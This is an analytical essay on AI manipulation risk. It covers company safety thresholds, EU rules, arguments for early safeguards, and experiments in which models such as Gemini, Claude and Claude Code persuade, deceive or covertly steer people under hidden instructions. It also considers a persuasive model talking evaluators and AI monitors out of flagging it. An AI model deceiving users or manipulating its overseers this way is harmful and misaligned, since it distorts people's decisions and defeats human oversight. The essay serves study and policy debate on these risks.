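In October 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fifteen pages to manipulation, including threat models, an assessment against the threshold, and outside testing. The executive summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review, lists the capability levels that Google cannot rule out the model approaching without safeguards. These concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Manipulation is not on the list, so Google appears to have judged that Gemini 4 Argon, like its predecessor, was not close to the manipulation threshold.

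The rest of the report fits the idea that safeguards follow thresholds. For cyberattacks and weapons, Google DeepMind tested how well its misuse safeguards cover dangerous requests and withstand attack. The chapter on misuse safeguards includes no such tests for manipulation.

A model that lacks such safeguards may readily try to persuade people of harmful things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to persuade people on harmful topics, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused almost every request on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the persuasion requests, and the researchers did not need any tricks to get round its safeguards.

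Google DeepMind's outside testers had reached a milder conclusion about the same model. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and few of the answers were overtly harmful. The two results need not conflict, because the two groups asked the model for different things, and a model can argue persuasively for something terrible without using overtly harmful language.

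Kowal and colleagues don't contradict Google's determination either, since they measured whether the model would try to persuade, not whether it would succeed. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused these requests even though neither company has a manipulation threshold. Hardly anyone would miss a model's ability to argue for child abuse, so the case for waiting is much weaker for this kind of safeguard than for one that would also stop the charity and the nurse.

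### Why similar abilities earn different ratings

Google mentions no alarm, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, reported early warnings in an assessment published in July 2025. The laboratory sets two lines for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line, which serves as the early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. No model crossed any red line, but most were already in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 422* (2025), the persuasion experiment involved about 9,000 people and found that more capable models tended to be more persuasive.

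| Who rated the models | Rating for persuasion or manipulation | What follows from the rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (2024–25) | Medium | The company may release the model |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, most models tested (2025) | Yellow zone | Stronger safeguards and a controlled release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Below the alert threshold | No extra safeguards under the framework |

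All three found models that can influence people about as well as, or somewhat better than, ordinary written arguments. They disagreed mostly about where to put the warning. The Shanghai researchers placed models in the yellow zone because they influenced people effectively. Google's alert threshold is just below a level defined by severe harm, so a model can influence people effectively enough to belong in the yellow zone and still be well short of Google's threshold.

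The two studies also made different comparisons. Google DeepMind compared a new model with its immediate predecessor and found no significant difference. The Shanghai researchers compared a range of models, which makes a gradual trend easier to see. A study of 610 people could easily miss a small improvement from one model to the next, even if such improvements add up over several generations.

Each design has a different weakness. A yellow light that is on for nearly every model shows regulators that the ability exists, but it can no longer signal a change. Google's alarm can still do that, but only if the company has set it in the right place.

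xAI, which makes the Grok models, also treats manipulation as an ability to measure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places it among "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that can serve good or bad ends, together with weapons and cyberattacks. The card covers malicious use and loss of control in separate chapters. xAI carries out these tests under its own framework, so a rating from xAI would not be directly comparable with one from Google or Shanghai either. A fair comparison would require the companies to share a test and agree on where the danger begins.

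### Vague words and unpublished numbers

Critics of Google's threshold can object that the word "substantially" is too vague. Many political scientists would call the opinion shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured enormous, while someone who noticed how much of it later faded might call it modest. The wording doesn't settle whether a model with that result has crossed the threshold, so Google is free to choose the reading that suits its release schedule.

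A defender can cite OpenAI's old persuasion tests to argue that an exact threshold is no better than a vague one if the test behind it is poor. Google openly describes the research as "nascent" and its threshold as exploratory. This is a fair defence of a broad definition, but a company with such a definition can still announce what score on its current test would worry it.

Google has not published its alert threshold for manipulation, only the test results and a statement that they were not near the threshold. It disclosed more about cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, but it solved none of 13 harder ones, so Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the danger level. Secrecy might make sense if publishing the manipulation threshold helped attackers choose a model, but a fraudster would learn little from it that he could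 not learn from the published results.

Mowshowitz complains more broadly about what companies call holistic assessment, in which they run many tests and then form an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the main developers' decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything. He also found many scores in the Gemini 4 report impossible to interpret. His complaint applies especially to manipulation, where the threshold contains no number and the alert value is private.

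### The clause about rival models

When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' models already offer. Suppose its next model reaches the manipulation threshold, and a rival already sells an equally manipulative model with weak safeguards. A fraudster whom Google turns away could use the rival's product, so Google's release would add little harm. Under the framework, Google may count this in favor of release. It may also relax its security recommendation on similar grounds.

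The reasoning is sound within limits. Strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and the safeguards still inconvenience honest users. Google states repeatedly that its measures will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. The first company whose model reaches the dangerous level cannot use the clause as an excuse, because no rival has an equally capable model.

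But every later company can use it. Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold by asking how much harm it would add to a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, Google can ask how much harm the release would add to a world that already has its rivals' models. Suppose the first unsafe model causes $10 billion of fraud a year, and five other companies then release models that each add $1 billion. Each of the five could call its contribution small, but together they would increase the fraud by half.

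The clause also rests on the assumption that people who want to manipulate others will look for the weakest safeguards. An organised fraud ring probably would, but a jealous husband who wants help undermining his wife's confidence may use whatever assistant is already on his phone. For a company with as many users as Google, a rival's weak safeguards are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the company's own would prevent. Misuse like the husband's would seldom reach the threshold on its own, but any estimate of the harm a release adds should include it.

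### European rules on manipulation

The European Union bans some manipulative practices under its AI Act and, through a code of practice, asks developers of the most capable models to manage the risk of manipulation in advance.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision bans systems that distort behavior by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

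If a lending app's chatbot invents a deadline to rush customers into a ruinous loan, the company could be breaking the law even if it never intended the harm, because the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies to what a system does to people, so a developer can hold a highly manipulative model without violating it.

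The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills some of that gap. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its definition covers targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers to strategically distort their beliefs or behavior. Unlike Google's threshold, the definition does not require the victims to be talking to the model.

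Companies that sign the code agree to divide each of the four risks into tiers, defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For each tier, the company describes in general terms the safeguards it would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

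These duties address several complaints about Google's framework. "Substantially" is not obviously measurable, and version 3.1 contains no estimated date for manipulation. Google may have given the Commission's AI Office more than it has published, since signatories send the office their full frameworks and need to publish only summaries. OpenAI's public document is harder to reconcile with the code. The code requires tiers for the four risks it names, including manipulation, and allows alternatives only for additional risks, but OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation.

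Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties by other means. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

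The code therefore allows thresholds but calls for more preparation than Google's framework promises. A company must describe its safeguards for a future tier even if its current models are nowhere near it, but the description can be very general. A company could write that it would "train the model to refuse, monitor use and close accounts" without having to build any of these safeguards, or test them on a manipulative model, before a model reached the tier.

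## The view that safeguards should come before the ability is observed

Google's framework allows the company to wait until a model nears the danger level before choosing safeguards against manipulation. Several writers on AI safety think that may be too late. They favour anticipatory safeguards, which a developer or government designs, or even puts in place, before anyone has observed the ability they guard against.

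The case for this is spread across forum essays, blog posts and interviews, and writers who supply one part of it often doubt another. It has four premises:

1. A model could become strongly manipulative without giving a clear warning.
2. It could influence the people who would have to notice the problem and respond.
3. Institutions adapt more slowly than models improve.
4. Some safeguards are cheap to prepare now.

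### Danger without a clear warning

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". His post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, gave no reason. If he was right, a model could be dangerously persuasive while still making obvious mistakes on other tasks, and anyone who judged it by its general intelligence would miss the danger.

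The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), gives a reason to prepare safeguards before the ability is observed. A developer can train a model to persuade by having it talk to people and asking them right afterwards what they think. She calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. A model learning to plan over months gets feedback far more slowly. The ability to persuade could therefore rise quickly once somebody decided to pay for it, perhaps in private.

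But Barnes thought extreme persuasion was unlikely to come early. She gave a 15% chance that "highly competent" persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. By "highly competent" she meant that people who knew in advance that a charismatic AI avatar might lie to them would still have an even chance of coming to trust it above their other sources of information, at least for a few days. She gave 30% to a companion that sways its user about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

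AI's progress in persuasion has looked gradual so far. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), reviews the experiments and concludes that AI systems had caught up with ordinary human persuaders by a couple of years ago and now beat the best ones in live conversation. Researchers published results along the way, giving fairly clear warning.

A slow change can still go unnoticed, though. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo expected persuasive technology and defences against it to improve gradually together, leaving society only somewhat worse at working out what is true. This still worried him, because it would also make society worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including those caused by AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda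 without "a clear moment where it's obvious what is going on".

Laboratory tests may also understate what models can do, because an ethics board would rarely allow a test in which the model lies as freely as a fraudster would. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's arguments near the 80th percentile of those on the ChangeMyView forum. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran the same model on the forum, where one of its accounts posed as a trauma counsellor. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that these accounts reached the 98th percentile. The two scores are not directly comparable, since OpenAI's raters only judged the quality of the arguments.

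### Unknown unknowns

A threshold also requires someone to have thought of the danger. Unknown unknowns are dangers nobody has thought of, as opposed to dangers people can name but not estimate. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a separate risk category for unknown unknowns, which the 2025 version dropped. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI would now revise its framework only after such a risk became known, when the point of the category was to take these risks seriously before anyone had identified them.

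His complaint did not depend on models already being persuasive. He had scored GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model, on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The lowest of its five scores was 1.5, for persuasion, and the highest was 2.2, for unknown unknowns.

The case of manipulation gives his worry some support, because AI can influence people in so many ways. Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools includes a "coach", which reads a conversation and tells a human user what to say but never talks to the target. Google's threshold, as worded, requires the victim to be talking to the model, so even a very effective coach might never reach it.

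It is unclear how a company could prepare for a category of manipulation it cannot describe. It has nothing to test, and it could use the category to justify any restriction. The category makes most sense as a reason for general precautions, such as investigating unexplained changes in users' behavior, because these do not require anyone to guess how the manipulation would work.

### How manipulation could disable the response

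Most dangerous technologies don't impair the judgment of the people who respond to them. If a criminal uses a model to make a virus, the doctors who detect the outbreak still want to stop it. But a manipulative model could change what responders believe about the danger, or whether they want to act.

In the starkest version of this argument, Mowshowitz says that a model persuasive enough to reach the Critical level of OpenAI's old scale could presumably convince people that it had not reached it. He adds that it might also convince other AI systems. This would matter to any developer that uses one model to check another's conversations.

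The effect can be less dramatic. Suppose officials at a consumer agency use an AI assistant to summarise complaints, including complaints about the assistant itself. It describes users who felt pressured as confused about their settings, and puts their complaints at the bottom of the list. The officials read the summary and close the file, and would say they had decided for themselves.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Barnes warns that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, and an official with a long queue may like to hear that a complaint is trivial. Altman described something similar six months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen published as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He imagines the whole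 world talking to one model that keeps learning from its conversations and "just subtly convinces you of something", which he finds scarier than misuse or a deliberate takeover.

Barnes points out that a persuader could have lasting control over people without converting them permanently. People may drift back to their old views after a conversation ends, but it is enough if they trust the persuader more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off, as the users of a daily assistant would.

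The premise is much weaker if the model has to win over everybody. Suppose 50 people are in a position to raise the alarm, and a model has a 90% chance of talking each of them out of it, which is far beyond anything researchers have measured. If the 50 people decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. There are also reasons to doubt the 90% figure. Cowen told Altman that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Barnes argues that there should be few easy tricks left because our ancestors were under evolutionary pressure to avoid being manipulated.

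The calculation's assumption of independence is doubtful. If all 50 get their news and summaries from the same assistant, one distortion can reach all of them at once, and a lone dissenter may fail to convince the other 49. It is more plausible that manipulation could delay and weaken a response without preventing it, but even this claim rests on reasoning rather than documented cases.

### Slow institutions

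Fortune (2026) covered Amodei's essay in January 2026 and quoted his doubt that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power AI is about to give us. He thinks AI agents that knew people for years could essentially brainwash many of them, perhaps most, into any ideology, and that defending against such propaganda would require comparably powerful AI. If so, people cannot count on gradually learning to resist it, as they did with older kinds of advertising.

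Lawmakers and researchers both lag behind new models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, and gained the power to fine the developers of such models only more than five years later. Linch notes that the studies published before June 2026 had looked only at models from 2024 and 2025.

Companies can act much faster. Altman told Conversations with Tyler that OpenAI heavily restricted ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 after finding that it sometimes encouraged delusions in vulnerable users. This required no new law. New technology also takes time to spread. Barnes expected companions and assistants to take several years to have much effect, which would give society some time to adjust.

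Much of that time has passed. According to Altman, about a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT every week less than three years after its launch. The quick response of 2025 also depended on recognisable victims. Altman was confident that OpenAI could deal with clear cases of people near a psychotic break. He was more worried about subtle influence on everyone else, which would give the company no obvious cases to react to.

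### Cheap preparation

Barnes lists several measures that developers could take before a dangerous model exists. They could train models to be truthful and neutral rather than to hold particular values, avoid tuning models on naive customer feedback, and prohibit manipulative uses of their products. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to use their products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their own favour.

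A promise costs almost nothing, but some of the other safeguards may be expensive, and neither writer gives figures for them. Customer feedback helps companies make products that people enjoy, so a company that stopped using it might lose users to one that kept using it. Barnes also concedes that ensuring truthfulness will be hard without locking in our existing biases and assumptions, because somebody has to decide what the model should treat as true.

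In its 2025 framework, OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards before the abilities arrive for the risks it tracks, such as biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who criticises most of the framework, gives the company credit for this. People who want the same for manipulation are asking OpenAI to extend a practice it already accepts.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads.

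The Collingridge dilemma supports early action because control gets harder with time. A developer can more easily change how an assistant learns from feedback before millions of people are attached to it. Manipulation could make the problem worse than Collingridge supposed, since he assumed people would eventually recognise the harm.

But early ignorance is equally part of the dilemma, and it has already misled people. Barnes guessed in 2021 that persuading most people depended mainly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty, and less on careful argument. Five years later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came from deploying large amounts of information quickly. A safeguard designed in 2021 to catch flattery and false friendship might have missed the models that now out-argue champion debaters.

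Collingridge thought the solution was to make choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be mistaken, not to forecast better. By that standard, a developer should build and test a monitor early and be ready to replace it, but a permanent ban on persuasive models would be a poor choice.

### A fear that no test could refute

In the same interview, Altman recalled a warning that had stuck with him, that people should never believe propaganda doesn't work on them, because "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet". No evidence could count against this claim. Elon Musk similarly predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would overwhelm many people, possibly including him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that he offered no evidence that such systems exist.

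Critics can fairly say that the argument for anticipatory safeguards can lead to the same conclusion whatever a test finds, which would make the test pointless. The developer needs safeguards if the test finds strong manipulation, and may still be said to need them if it finds none, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have fooled them. The suspicion that a model has fooled its testers also applies equally to every model, including GPT-3, so it cannot help anyone decide which ones to restrict.

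Tadepalli points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use the models that beat human experts in experiments. If these models were as powerful in practice, he argues, their effects should be visible, but he finds no evidence of them. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI's ability to persuade, broadly defined, is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's.

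The fear of AI manipulation can be tested if it is stated carefully. Barnes's definition of highly competent persuasion almost describes an experiment, and a model would not meet the definition if few forewarned people came to trust it. Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies, so outsiders can check such claims too. Advocates of early safeguards would be more convincing if they said in advance which results would lead them to relax a safeguard.

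### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can flag mostly harmless conversations when manipulation is rare. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day, and 1 in 100,000 involves serious manipulation. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 900 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations and about a million harmless ones. For every real case it caught, more than 1,100 harmless conversations would lead to a warning, a refusal or a stranger reading the messages.

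Public warnings can also be wrong. Barnes has the impression that most past fears about society losing its grip on the truth were mistaken, such as the belief that social media increases polarisation. She therefore asks for stronger evidence than usual before anyone treats AI persuasion as a major problem. She also describes how fear of manipulation could itself do harm, if people try to limit themselves and their children to material that matches their ideology. In her extreme scenario, society splits into completely isolated groups.

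These drawbacks are a good reason not to switch on a crude monitor early, but a much weaker reason not to build one and test it on simulated conversations, since that inconveniences no users.

### What people would lose

Persuasion by AI can also do a lot of good. Felix Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), mentions helping people quit smoking, and Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the University of Birmingham that AI might persuade people to eat better.

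The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later.

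Linch points out that the researchers did not compare the model with a human persuader, so the experiments cannot show whether a patient and well-informed friend would have done as well. But he considers the results far better than those of earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs, and few believers have a friend who knows the details of their theory and will discuss them at any hour.

An anticipatory safeguard could prevent much or little of this, depending on its design. A rule that a model must never try to change a user's mind would have prevented all of these conversations. A rule against false claims would have barely affected them, since a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But that rule would also allow a chatbot to frighten a woman into stopping her medicine by truthfully telling her that it doubles her risk of a blood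 clot.

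## What experiments on people show that models can and cannot do

Whether early safeguards are worthwhile depends partly on how much models already influence people. In experiments, models have been most persuasive when they argued about a single question with a willing listener. Results are more mixed when models include arguments in their responses during everyday use, and there is little evidence so far that adding manipulative tactics to ordinary argument makes models much more persuasive.

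### Arguing with strangers about policy

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss British policy proposals by text with either a human stranger or one of several leading AI models, without telling them which. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

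| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. The best individual human, a debater, shifted them by an estimated 9.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

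AI's lead over humans in persuasion is recent. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, cited by Tadepalli, found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average.

Training the human debaters did not help much. The researchers gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. These debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI's replies worked much better. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters.

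Speed mattered because it let the AI say more. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

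This makes it hard to say whether the result counts as rational persuasion. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by giving information, but rational persuasion requires that people can examine the evidence, and hardly anyone can check more than two claims a minute while also replying to them.

### Changing how people say they will vote

People may be less committed to their views on a policy proposal than to their choice of president. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

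In the American experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, cautioned that saying how one will vote is not the same as voting that way. A month later, about a third of the American effect remained.

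These are large effects for politics. The presidential advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested shifted ratings by the equivalent of a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was roughly three times as large, although the two studies asked different questions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. In its two survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Kalla had reason to expect small effects, because he is one of the two political scientists who had put the average effect of campaign contact in general elections at zero.

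Part of AI models' persuasive advantage over advertising comes from conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message.

Lin's team told all participants that they were talking to AI, and the chatbots still swayed some of them, so a label saying "this is an AI" is unlikely to be much of a safeguard by itself. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that the researchers randomised the direction of persuasion so that the experiments would not tilt opinion overall. Chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. Most of the claims that the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones.

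### Getting people to act

Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, so researchers have also asked people to give something up. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

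Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger gifts from those who did. When the researchers gave the participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

The contest was real but limited. The canvassers could use only text, and the participants were giving away a pound they had just received from the researchers. The result does not show that an AI could persuade a stranger to give away a large sum of their own money, such as a month's wages.

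A model that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and donate money, but the effects on opinions were not correlated with the effects on actions. The information-heavy style that works best for changing opinions was less effective at getting people to take political action. In the charity experiment, the researchers instead had the model describe concretely what a donation would achieve.

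Google's threshold requires a model to change both beliefs and behavior. A simpler test that measures only opinion change could overstate or understate what a model can get people to do.

### Steering people to wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied deception with a quiz rather than political opinions, because researchers cannot mark an opinion as wrong. Each of 888 people answered ten questions about trivia, visual illusions and future events, choosing between two answers and earning money for correct ones. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024) or a human who earned a bonus for success.

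For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

| | Claude | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55% | 62% |

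People working alone got 70% right. Claude's false arguments therefore lowered its partners' accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as the humans' false arguments lowered theirs. This was deception, and so a form of manipulation, under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. This experiment is probably the clearest demonstration that a model can manipulate people better than motivated humans can, although the stakes were tiny.

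Claude's lead over the humans was about 13 points on the first question and then shrank by about a point per question, mostly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterward the rate at which people followed its advice fell from 73% to 61%. People who had the same experience with a human partner did not become more wary.

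In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was not reliably more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, but it was better than they were at deceiving people.

People learn to distrust a chatbot they have caught misleading them, which is encouraging. But the quiz made this unusually easy, because the persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time and many of the questions covered things people already knew. A competent swindler would be harder to catch, because they would give good advice for weeks and lie only once.

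### Hidden aims

In all of these experiments, the conversation was about the thing the persuader wanted to change. An everyday assistant with a hidden political aim would get fewer chances to persuade, because its users mostly want help with something else.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. They randomly gave each person one of three things:

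- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single conversation of open persuasion shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

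The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about a seventh of AI's effect on opinions lasted five to ten months. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, about 3 of its 21 points would remain, still more than the covert chatbot's effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. This is the best experimental support for doubting that manipulation needs a threshold. But a weak effect can add up over a large audience. If 50 million voters used such a chatbot, a shift of one percentage point would be half a million people.

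Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a very different result from an experiment on professional judgement. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A hidden instruction gave the agent a randomly chosen side to promote on each choice, according to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent also had instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

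The analysts chose the AI agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026) reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, but only 15% credited them to the AI.

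The influence was weaker on the question that mattered most to the fictional client. When the agent had favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it had favoured something else. With only 50 people, that gap could be chance. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but the 86% figure is too far from 50% for either problem to explain it.

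It is reasonable to go along with a colleague who has a good argument for one of two equally defensible methods, so the analysts were not necessarily being gullible. But this means that whoever writes the hidden instruction can decide which method a whole profession uses, and few of its members would notice.

Hiding the aim does not seem to be why the eight-week campaign was so weak, since the coding agent's aim was hidden too. The analysts had to make a decision they had few strong feelings about, and the agent argued about that exact decision. Velez and colleagues' participants already had views on a political question that came up only occasionally. A hidden aim is probably most dangerous when people bring the decision to the chatbot themselves, as when they ask where to put their savings.

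### Instructions to manipulate

Apart from the quiz, these experiments mostly tested argument. Akbulut and colleagues set out to test manipulation, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in nine studies. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and extended the 610-person test that Google DeepMind had reported when it released the model.

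About a third of the participants formed the control group and turned over one-sided flashcards. Everyone else talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to support a policy or prefer a riskier fund. The researchers gave it one of two instructions:

- **Manipulative instruction:** Gemini should pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.
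- **Plain instruction:** Gemini should pursue the same goal, without inventing misinformation or deceiving the person. The instruction did not mention manipulative tactics.

The plain instruction gave Gemini an aim without asking for manipulative tactics, as a company might when it sets up a sales assistant. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of Gemini's replies under this instruction contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% under the manipulative instruction.

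The researchers then looked at what people believed and did. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser or stake a bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

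| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moved further towards the side they already leaned to | Both instructions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | The plain instruction did worse than the cards |
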